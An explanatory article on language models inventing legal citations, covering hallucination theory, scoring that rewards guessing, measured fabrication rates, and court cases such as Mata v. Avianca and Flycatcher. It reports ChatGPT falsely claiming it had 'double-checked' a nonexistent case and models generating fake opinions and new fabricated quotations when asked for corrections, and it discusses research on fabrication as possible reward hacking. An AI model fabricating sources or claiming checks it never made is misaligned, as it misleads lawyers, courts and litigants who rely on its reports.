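# Language models that claim checks they never made: fabricated legal citations and false double-checking

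## How a language model comes to cite a case that does not exist

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, after training on a very large collection of documents. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Lawyers, judges and people who represent themselves in court use language models to draft legal documents, and some of these drafts cite decisions that no court issued. Researchers call plausible but false output of any kind "hallucination". The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, in which lawyers filed fake decisions generated by ChatGPT after it told one of them that it had double-checked.

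Such filings are now common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Not all of these matters involve invented cases. In 933, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

### What a citation is, and what checking one takes

A citation identifies a court decision by where it is printed. In the citation 925 F.3d 1339, "F.3d" stands for the Federal Reporter, third series, which prints decisions of the US federal courts of appeals. The citation points to page 1339 of volume 925, and if it is correct, a decision begins on that page.

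Court filings add more information to this core. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) breaks down the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). Aves and Shah are the parties, and 997 F.2d 762 is the reference. The extra number, 767, is a "pincite", the page that supports the point being made. The brackets give the court and the year. All these parts have to agree with one another.

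Checking a citation takes several steps, and the later ones are slower. The checker looks up the reference to see whether a decision begins on the cited page and, if one does, whether its name matches the name in the filing. The checker then has to read the decision, compare any quotation word for word, and judge whether the decision supports the point for which the filing cites it. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in real filings into five types that roughly follow this order: a citation to nothing, a name that belongs to a different case, a wrong pincite (the specific page cited), a misquotation, and a real case that does not support the filing's point. In a companion article, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they point out that a database lookup can catch the first two types, but catching the other three requires the text of the opinion.

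A fabricated citation here means a citation to a decision that does not exist, or one whose name and reference belong to different decisions.

A failed search in a free database is a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't prove that anyone invented the case. CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit, does not hold everything that the commercial database Westlaw does. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them. Most of those carried identifiers that only the commercial services use.

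*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day deadline for appeals, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the first rule would pass checks that the rule exists and is on topic, but it would still give this person the wrong deadline.

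### Why the form comes easily and the fact does not

A language model working on its own writes a citation as it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. A full answer takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds, none of which involves a database lookup. Some products connect the model to a search engine, but without that connection the model can use only the prompt and the patterns it learned in training.

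Suppose a draft has reached the words "See Smith v." The training text contains a vast number of passages that begin this way and continue in the same order, with a surname or company name, a comma, a number, "F.3d", another number, and then a court and a year in brackets. Lawyers follow the Bluebook, a published manual that fixes this order. Such a regular pattern is among the easiest things for a model to learn.

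A model can also learn some of the links between the parts of a citation. Volume numbers rise over time, so volume 925 of the third series goes with 2019, and a model that has processed enough citations will seldom put 1996 after it. This makes an invented citation more convincing, though the case still doesn't exist. The model can't use such patterns to work out which page goes with a particular pair of names, because the page number depends on the length of the earlier decisions in the volume.

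Language models fabricate academic references in a similar way. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references written by two OpenAI models. They found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%, often by pairing real authors with nonexistent titles.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors such as invented case citations come from fitting a model to the statistics of language, and would appear under other designs as well. They consider it too shallow to blame word-by-word writing, in which a model that has written "925 F.3d" has to put something after it, since a human speaker also produces one word at a time.

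### Rare facts

Their argument starts from a simpler task than writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random errors, and ask a program to sort the true from the false. A language model can do this job if one labels a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must also write badly, because it is giving false statements the kind of probability that true ones get. Kalai and colleagues prove the following bound:

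err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies when sorting valid from erroneous ones ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. In the paper's running example of birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text. It is small after ordinary training, because if it were large, rescaling the probabilities would improve the fit. Since both terms are small, the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting.

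How well a model can tell true statements from false ones depends on the kind of fact. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, so a model can know it only if it appeared often enough in the training text for the model to learn it.

For arbitrary facts like these, the paper gives a second bound based on the "singleton rate", the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The error rate is at least the singleton rate, apart from correction terms that are small when the training set is large and there are many possible wrong answers. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, one should expect a model fresh from this training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. When many items in a sample appear only once, probably many more have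 not appeared at all, and the singletons give an estimate of how many. The bound extends an earlier one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know".

Case citations seem to fit this theory well, though not perfectly. Courts cite a few landmark decisions thousands of times, so a model should have little trouble with *Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S. 668. A trial court's ruling that two later opinions mention is much more like the stranger's birthday. The theorem assumes that right answers are random and independent of one another, which is close to true of names and pages but less so of volumes and years. Studies of academic references also fit the theory. One study summarised in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that GPT-3.5 became less reliable on economics topics as the requests became more specialised.

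Fabrication is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to all others. It would never hallucinate, and the bound allows this because the system would be badly miscalibrated in the sense of δ. After the first stage of training, developers do a good deal of further training, called post-training, which uses ratings of the model's answers. They could use it to push models in this direction, but models still guess.

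### Scoring that rewards a guess

In the second half of the paper, Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better even when p is one in a hundred. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests is therefore tuning it to guess. Of the ten widely used benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade this way and the tenth gives at most partial credit for abstaining.

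They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated confidence threshold. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain. This scoring is surely closer to a lawyer's situation, where a missing citation means an extra search and an invented one can lead to a sanction.

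The mathematics of the scoring argument is hard to dispute, but Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to find out how much real fabrication it explains. He put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models. Some were "base" models, which had been through only the first stage of training, and others were post-trained versions of the same models. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training. He then changed only the prompt. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three base models they came from, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone does not explain the increase.

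That is roughly what one would expect if training rewards answers that look well sourced. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. He concedes that training a model to follow instructions could produce the same results, since such a model will supply citations when a user asks for them. To test whether the reward is responsible, someone would have to change it during training and see how the citations change.

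Models' reluctance to abstain is easier to demonstrate than to explain. Demir used passages from US court opinions in which a judge cites a case and states its holding (the point of law it decided). He removed the holding and offered each model five candidates plus the option "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, the right holding was not among the candidates. Six text-generating models still chose one of the wrong holdings in 38% to 86% of those items. When the right holding was on the list, they chose "none" less than 8% of the time. The models clearly leaned towards giving an answer, though most were cheap models on low reasoning settings, and the best products would probably do better.

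### How often models fabricate citations

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) reports the first large measurement, which is now of historical interest only. The researchers asked 2023 models questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that the rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. These rates don't measure how often models put false citations in a draft.

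The best evidence on drafting comes from Liu and colleagues. They took real filings in which courts had found AI-generated errors and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt gives the facts of a case and asks for an objection, with citations to relevant cases, to a ruling that denied a poor litigant a waiver of court fees. The researchers gave 92 prompts to each of eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, all of which had at some point been the default for free users. The models produced over 8,000 citations, and the researchers checked all of them against CourtListener and Westlaw.

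They counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no real case or if its case name did not match its reference. For instance, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the decision at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They did not count real cases cited for the wrong point, so the rates are lower bounds on what a careful reader would find wrong.

The GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The best of the GPT-4o models, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, but the rate rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o model is statistically significant (p = 0.001). The experiment covers only one company's free models, so it provides little evidence about the strongest paid ones. However, many people without a lawyer use free models.

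The work of checking citations depends on their number as well as the fabrication rate, and newer models put more citations into each document. Every citation needs checking because a reader can't tell by looking which are false. If a model fabricates 6.57% of its citations, each independently of the rest, a brief with ten citations has a roughly even chance of containing at least one fabrication, and a brief with thirty has about an 87% chance. At a rate of 1.23%, a brief with thirty citations still has about a 31% chance.

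The cases that models cite have also become more obscure. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 later citations per case, while the median for one of the GPT-4o models was 105. An obscure case may well suit the argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to recognise it and a free database is less likely to hold it. If the case does not exist, there is no clear point at which to stop searching. When the person filing does not check the citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to.

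### Later models

The drafting experiment stops at GPT-5.1, and models have improved a great deal since. The nearest figures for late 2026 cover statutes rather than cases. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions, without any search tool, and checked whether each section of law they cited exists. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, invented 53% of its citations.

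This finding may not apply to case law. The sections of a statute are numbered in sequence, so almost any number within the range belongs to a real section, whereas most page numbers in a law report are not the first page of a case. A real section can also be the wrong one to cite, so the researchers also scored how far the sections a model cited from memory overlapped with those the court had relied on, where 1 is a perfect match. The large providers' commercial models mostly scored between 0.26 and 0.60.

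*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 5,140 citations from 15 models. Only 1.6% pointed to a legal norm that does not exist, but 45.2% pointed to a real norm that did not support the claim. The best model, GPT-5.4, got 90.3% of its citations right.

Recent results for US case law are less encouraging, though they come from somewhat older models and a much harsher test. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models legal problems taken from real opinions and asked them to name, from memory, the authorities the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. A real, relevant case counted as a miss if the court had not cited it, so the scores do not measure how often models invented cases. However, for 20 of the 21 models, over 94% of the low-scoring answers still named a specific case or citation. Telling the models to admit uncertainty made some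 abstain more often, but it did not make the remaining citations more accurate.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims from about 60% to about 30%, averaged over legal, medical, research and coding questions. A claim counted as unsupported if its source did not exist, or if the source was real but did not contain what the model attributed to it. Even with search, the model still commonly attributed claims to real sources that did not contain them.

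On this evidence, the strongest current models seldom invent statutes. They probably also invent fewer cases than their predecessors, but nobody has yet rerun the drafting experiment on them. A good model is now more likely to cite a real authority where it doesn't belong, and a quick lookup will not catch that error.

### A claim about a case and a claim about a check

All of these rates concern statements about the law. The double-checking in *Mata* was a statement of another kind.

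Verification means comparing a claim with a source outside the model's own output, such as a legal database, so a model's statement "I checked that this case exists" is true only if that comparison took place. The evidence for it is the record of what the model and its software did during the session. Whether the case exists is a separate question, which anyone with a complete enough database can settle regardless of how the model produced the citation. The model generates the statement about checking token by token, just as it generates the citation, so it can write that statement whether or not it has checked anything.

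A model can be wrong about whether a case exists but right that it checked, or the reverse. A model with a search tool might run a real search, misread the results and report that an invented case is genuine. A model with no tools might name a real decision from memory and falsely add that it has confirmed the decision on Westlaw. A lawyer who looks up the citation will catch the first error but not the second, because the decision exists.

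## Mata v. Avianca: the chatbot that said it had double-checked

On 27 August 2019, a metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's left knee during an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability for international flights, gives a passenger two years to sue. Mata's lawyers sued in July 2020, but Avianca had filed for bankruptcy that May, which automatically froze lawsuits against it, and the two sides later agreed to drop the suit. The lawyers sued again on 2 February 2022, nearly two and a half years after the accident. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late.

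Mata's side wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the two-year limitation period. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the response. He had practised for about thirty years, almost entirely in state courts and state agencies, and could not appear in this federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the response. The main account of what followed is Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of 22 June 2023.

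### The filing of 1 March 2023

The firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account. It used Fastcase, a cheaper database, and a billing error had cut off its access to federal cases there. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine".

Schwartz started by telling ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy tolled the time limit. ChatGPT described the law in general terms, cited no cases, and concluded that tolling applied. Schwartz then typed "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and each time got descriptions of decisions that suited his argument. In all three prompts, he assumed that such decisions existed.

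The *Affirmation in Opposition* that LoDuca (2023) signed relies above all on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), a decision that ChatGPT had made up. The filing quotes a long passage in which a federal appeals court supposedly agrees that bankruptcy tolls the Convention's time limit. That passage cites an earlier decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237, which the filing also quotes at length, and the *Zicherman* passage cites *Miller v. United Airlines*. ChatGPT had made up these two decisions as well, but a reader who looked nothing up would have seen a settled line of authority going back to 1999.

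LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the document's contents were true. He had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases.

### The airline's reply and the court's orders

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they could find did not support the points they were cited for. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the key passages in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. The lawyers had searched for *Varghese* by name and by reference and found no case "bearing any resemblance to it". They found a real *Zicherman*, but it was a 1996 Supreme Court decision that did not deal with the time limit. One of the lawyers, Bart Banino, later told a reporter that his firm specialised in aviation law and could tell that the cases were not real. According to the news story, which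 the AI Incident Database reproduces, they also had an inkling that a chatbot was involved.

Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the filing. Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find several of them. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions and warned that he would dismiss the suit if LoDuca did not comply.

### How a citation grew into an opinion

The *Memorandum of Law* by Schwartz's lawyers, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), recounts that he asked ChatGPT for the text of *Varghese* during his research, and that the answer began "Certainly! Here's a brief excerpt". When he needed copies of the nine decisions, he went back to ChatGPT for six and printed two from Fastcase. He reported that he could not locate the ninth, *Zicherman*, although the March filing had quoted it at length.

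LoDuca also signed the *Affidavit* filed on 25 April (LoDuca, 2023). It warned that the six opinions might be incomplete, being "only what is made available by online database", but did not name the database. Willison noticed that five of the exhibits were scanned screenshots of ChatGPT, with the site's down-arrow button still visible.

Someone who asks a language model for the text of a nonexistent decision has already supplied its name, reference, court and outcome. The model then generates what usually follows these details: a docket number (the court's file number for the case), a panel of judges, facts, reasoning and citations to other cases. In this way, a one-line fabrication became several pages that contained new fabricated citations.

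Schwartz later said that the captions, the judges' names and the detailed facts had made the opinions look authentic. These details came from the same model as the citations, so they were not independent evidence that the cases existed.

The opinions also contain contradictions and errors. In *Varghese*, Susan Varghese sues over the death of George Scaria Varghese, but the plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy changes from one kind to another without explanation, and the text breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". *Petersen v. Iran Air* confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent. *Miller* applies a treaty on international flights to the real crash of a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs.

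### What a real check found

The longer texts gave Avianca's lawyers more to check. On 26 April they told the court that they had searched Westlaw for *Varghese* and *Miller* and found neither. They had also entered the docket numbers into PACER, the federal courts' electronic record system, and got different cases.

Castel asked the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit about *Varghese*, which that appeals court had supposedly decided. According to his *Order to Show Cause* of 4 May (Castel, 2023), the clerk replied that nobody named Varghese, or "Vargese", had been a party to any case there since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010. The docket number, 18-13694, belonged to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis had *Varghese*. The page cited for it, 925 F.3d 1339, is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision from another court that begins on page 1291.

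Castel's June opinion gives enough detail to compare eight of the fabricated citations with what the law reports contain:

| Fabricated citation | Decision at that reference |
|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar*, from p. 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, from p. 1235 (11th Cir. 2008) |
| *Miller*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, from p. 352 (3d Cir. 1999) |
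| *Petersen*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, from p. 121 (D.D.C. 2012) |
| *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, from p. 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) |
| *General Wire Spring*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley*, from p. 709 (4th Cir. 1977) |
| *Zaunbrecher*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life*, from p. 1269 (11th Cir. 2014) |
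| *In re BDC 56*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th*, from p. 455 (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) |

The year is right for the volume in all eight citations, and the court is right in four. Only two of the page numbers are the first page of a decision. This pattern fits what a model can and cannot learn about citations. Two of the names belong to real cases with the same volume number in a different series. The real *Zicherman* and *In re BDC 56* are at 516 U.S. 217 and 330 F.3d 111.

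*Varghese* also cites real decisions with correct names and references. These citations would pass a database lookup, but the decisions don't contain the words it attributes to them or support the points it cites them for.

People can also miss fabricated citations they already know about. When Schwartz's lawyers filed their brief on sanctions, its table of authorities listed *Varghese*, *Miller* and *Zicherman* among the real cases. The lawyers caught and corrected the mistake themselves.

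### The screenshots

In an *Affidavit* sworn on 24 May and filed the next day, Schwartz (2023) admitted that he had used ChatGPT. This was the first time either lawyer had told the court that the cases were fabricated. He wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content" and attached phone screenshots of three questions and answers. *Reason* magazine (2023) transcribed the exchanges in *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"*.

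Schwartz first asked, "is varghese a real case". ChatGPT answered yes, gave the full citation and repeated that it "is a real case". This was a false statement about the law, but ChatGPT did not claim to have looked anything up.

He then asked, "What is your source". The answer began with an apology for "the confusion earlier", though the previous answer in the screenshots had been a plain yes. It continued, "Upon double-checking, I found that the case [citation] does indeed exist", and added that the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

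The statements that the case exists and that the two databases hold it are false, and anyone with a subscription to them could have shown this. Those statements are about the world outside the model, while "Upon double-checking, I found" is about the model's own conduct. It describes a check, made between one answer and the next, that turned up the case. This is a false verification claim, meaning a statement that a check took place when none did.

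The answer also didn't include a source, which Schwartz had asked for. The sentence mentioning Westlaw and LexisNexis is only a claim that the case can be found there, though it is easy to misread as a report that the model had searched them.

Finally Schwartz asked, "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT answered that they were real and could be found in "reputable legal databases". This was false of five more decisions, but ChatGPT did not claim to have checked them. Its only statement about its own conduct was that it had provided the cases, which was true.

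The exchange contains several false statements about the law and the databases, but only one false claim about checking. Disproving the claim of double-checking requires knowing what the software could do at the time.

### Which version, and what it could reach

Castel's opinion refers only to "ChatGPT" and doesn't specify the model. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so Schwartz must have used a version of GPT-3.5 to research the 1 March filing. Paying subscribers could choose GPT-4 from mid-March, so the April excerpts and the screenshots could have come from it. But GPT-3.5 is much more likely for these too, because Schwartz had used ChatGPT only once or twice before this case, when his children showed it to him, and nothing in the filings suggests that he paid for it.

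The ordinary version of ChatGPT had no connection to the web, Westlaw or LexisNexis. "No, it did not 'double-check'", Willison wrote at the time, adding that ChatGPT could not do this. However, OpenAI began offering web browsing to all its paying subscribers in mid-May 2023, and Schwartz may have asked his questions that month. The transcript shows no search or link, though, and Westlaw and LexisNexis require a paid account, which the firm didn't have.

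ChatGPT's statements about what it can look up are poor evidence, whether it claims access or denies it. Around the same time, a lawyer writing for the National Institute of Military Justice asked it about *Solorio v. United States*. It answered that it could find no specific information on such a case and had no real-time access to the internet. It was right about the internet, but *Solorio* is a well-known 1987 Supreme Court decision.

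Whichever version he used, the claim to have found the case was false. Castel established that *Varghese* was in neither database, so even a real search of both would not have found it.

### When Schwartz asked

It is unclear whether Schwartz asked the chatbot if *Varghese* was real before or after he filed, because the screenshots are undated and he gave the court two different accounts.

His affidavit in May strongly suggested to Castel that he had asked ChatGPT before one of the two filings and that the answer had misled him. In a second sworn statement on 6 June, which *Reason* printed at length in *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he said he had asked only after the order of 4 May. He said that by then he "highly suspected" the case was not real, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was responding without regard for the truth.

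The brief that Maulsby and colleagues filed the same day contains both versions. Its account of the facts says Schwartz already knew that *Varghese* did not exist and questioned ChatGPT to show how far it would go to mislead him. Six pages later, the brief argues that when ChatGPT assured him the cases were real, he "did not think he needed to doubt this assurance".

If the June account is true, the double-checking answer did not influence either filing. Schwartz would have relied on the citations, the excerpts and his belief that a search engine could not make up a case. The screenshots would still be good evidence of what ChatGPT generated when someone questioned a citation, but they would not explain how the fake cases reached the court. Castel did not decide which account was true, but he held that the "shifting and contradictory explanations" damaged Schwartz's credibility and supported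 a finding of bad faith.

### What the judge held about the lawyers

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who submits a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. When the other side asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough. Here the judge had raised the matter himself, so he had to find "subjective bad faith", which requires more than carelessness. Bad faith can include "conscious avoidance", which means deliberately not confirming a fact that one knows is highly probable.

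Schwartz's lawyers argued that he had misunderstood a new product. They said the warning on ChatGPT's home page, that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information", would not have led a reasonable person to expect entire invented cases. At the hearing on 8 June, one of them said that when Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, it "doubled down and kept lying to him", according to Lee's live report, *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*.

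This is a fair defence of the first mistake, and Castel's findings against Schwartz are consistent with it. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would merely have been unreasonable, and he based Schwartz's violation on the affidavit of 25 April. By that date Schwartz had read Avianca's reply and had understood from the April orders that the court could not find the cases either. He had also looked for the full *Varghese* decision himself. Asked at the hearing what he found, he answered, "I couldn't find it." It is unclear whether he searched before the March filing or only before the April one, but either way he submitted the case to the court without mentioning the failed search.

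Schwartz explained that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, but the citation was to the Federal Reporter, a series of printed volumes. He testified that he took "F.3d" to mean "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe him, and noted that Schwartz had then agreed under questioning that it meant the third edition of the Federal Reporter.

Castel counted other conduct against Schwartz. Schwartz had sworn that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, when his only other research was a failed attempt on Fastcase. He also did not mention ChatGPT in the April affidavit.

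LoDuca never used the chatbot, and the findings against him have little to do with it. He read none of the cases he cited and did not read Avianca's reply. He swore to the April affidavit without knowing whether it was true. When he asked for more time to produce the cases, he told the court he was on vacation. In fact Schwartz was away, and Castel found that the lie had helped conceal that Schwartz was doing the work.

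Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply in March or the orders in April. On 22 June he imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to send letters enclosing the sanctions ruling to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He accepted that their remorse was sincere and that they had not acted for financial gain. The firm said it would comply but disagreed that anyone there had acted in bad faith, as the ABA Journal reported in *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel also dismissed Mata's claim against the airline.

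## Later court cases in which AI was used to check AI

After *Mata v. Avianca*, other lawyers who had filed fabricated citations or quotations told courts that they had tried to check or correct their work. In several cases, they did so by giving the draft back to the AI system that wrote it or to a different one. The court records usually show how the check failed but seldom include the AI's answers, so it is hard to tell whether a model falsely claimed to have checked something or a lawyer merely assumed that it had.

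### Asking the same model again

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a case in a Louisiana federal court, a lawyer named Wilkins used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a brief. He gave the draft to a human law clerk, who found that Claude had made up quotations. Wilkins then showed Claude the errors, left it to correct them, and filed the new version without reviewing it. In an order of 18 May 2026, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. wrote that "Claude just made up more stuff". *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints the main part of the order.

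A model that is told a quotation is false still does not have the real words. Unless it can open the court's opinion, it can only delete the quotation or generate another one. The clerk's check was good, but it covered a text that Wilkins never filed. He has since promised that "a human with a law degree" will check every citation and quotation as the last step before filing.

Edwards praised Wilkins for his candour and fined him $1,000. Edwards found it hard to understand how a lawyer who already knew about the false quotations could have "blindly and solely trusted Claude" to fix them. The passages that The Volokh Conspiracy prints show that Wilkins relied on Claude, but they include no statement by Claude that it had checked the new quotations.

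Few court records seem to report an AI's assurance that a case was real. One exception is *Mavundla*, decided in January 2025, in which lawyers cited several nonexistent cases to the High Court in Pietermaritzburg, South Africa. The citation for one of these, "Hassan v Coetzee", included a court, a year and a plausible principle of company law. The judge asked ChatGPT about one of the nonexistent cases. According to the legal website familylaws.co.za, ChatGPT said that the case existed and explained its principles.

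Unlike Steven Schwartz in *Mata*, the judge had no argument to defend, but he got the same kind of answer. This was one question to one version of ChatGPT, so it does not show how often such a question produces a false yes. As the website describes it, ChatGPT's confirmation of the case was a false statement about the law rather than a false claim of verification, since the website does not mention ChatGPT saying it had looked the case up.

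Chatbot answers seldom reach the record, and judges usually have no reason to ask for them. A judge deciding whether a lawyer broke the rules needs the filing, the signature and a database search. Schwartz attached screenshots of his chat because he was trying to explain himself. We can therefore infer little about how often chatbots give assurances from how rarely court records quote them.

### Giving the draft to a second AI

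In *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2025), an immigration lawyer in Western Australia prepared submissions with Anthropic's Claude and then used Microsoft's Copilot to check them, but they still cited cases that do not exist. Judge Gerrard referred the lawyer to the disciplinary authorities. Neilson, in *Lawyers Weekly*, quotes the judge as saying that clients in such cases may feel they paid for a lawyer and got "an amateurish and perfunctory online search". The lawyer is known to have relied on Copilot, but Copilot's output is not known.

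The lawyer's method is less reliable than an ordinary second opinion because the two language models have learned from much of the same public text. If one accepts a citation, the other often will too. Their agreement is good evidence only if at least one of them has looked the case up.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, the lawyer said that he had written the first drafts himself. He then "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the result through other AI platforms to check for errors. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of cases that the software company compared with the court orders, reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cited cases were real, so a search for their names would have missed most of the problem. The lawyer admitted that he had not read the enhanced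 briefs before filing them, and the court fined him $10,000. The case again documents only reliance on AI checking, because Vaquill AI does not report what the checking platforms answered.

### Three rounds of AI review in Flycatcher

The fullest account of AI checking comes from the federal court that decided *Mata*. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in a trademark lawsuit. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against his client. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, found that at least thirteen of the cases the brief cited did not exist, and that eight real cases did not contain the words Feldman quoted from them.

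In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, decided on 5 February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla spends several pages trying to work out how Feldman had checked his citations. Feldman said under oath that he found cases through vLex (a research service with some AI features), Google Scholar and ordinary Google searches. He said he then used AI to review the brief three times, first running some of the arguments through vLex, then using a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally running the brief "through AI to check again". He suggested that the false citations had entered during this review and that he had mistaken them for corrections.

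Failla did not believe this, mainly because the explanation kept changing and was incoherent. The only explanation she accepted was that AI had hallucinated the citations and Feldman had never properly checked them. She did not establish what each tool did and quoted none of their answers, so it is unclear whether the AI review missed errors, added some, or took place as Feldman described. Feldman agreed that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He knew of a law library where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis, but said he "didn't have the time" to go.

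Feldman's methods without AI were also weak. When he could not get an unpublished case, he looked for other decisions that cited it. Failla pointed out that this shows only what another court thought the case said. She wrote that those decisions can be useful, but a lawyer still has to read the case itself.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. His response in July contained another false quotation, attributed to the *Mata* decision. The words came from a law firm's article about *Mata*. Feldman said that he had used AI, a tool called NotebookLM, only to review the response and confirm that it matched the information he had. Failla concluded that AI had produced the false quotation.

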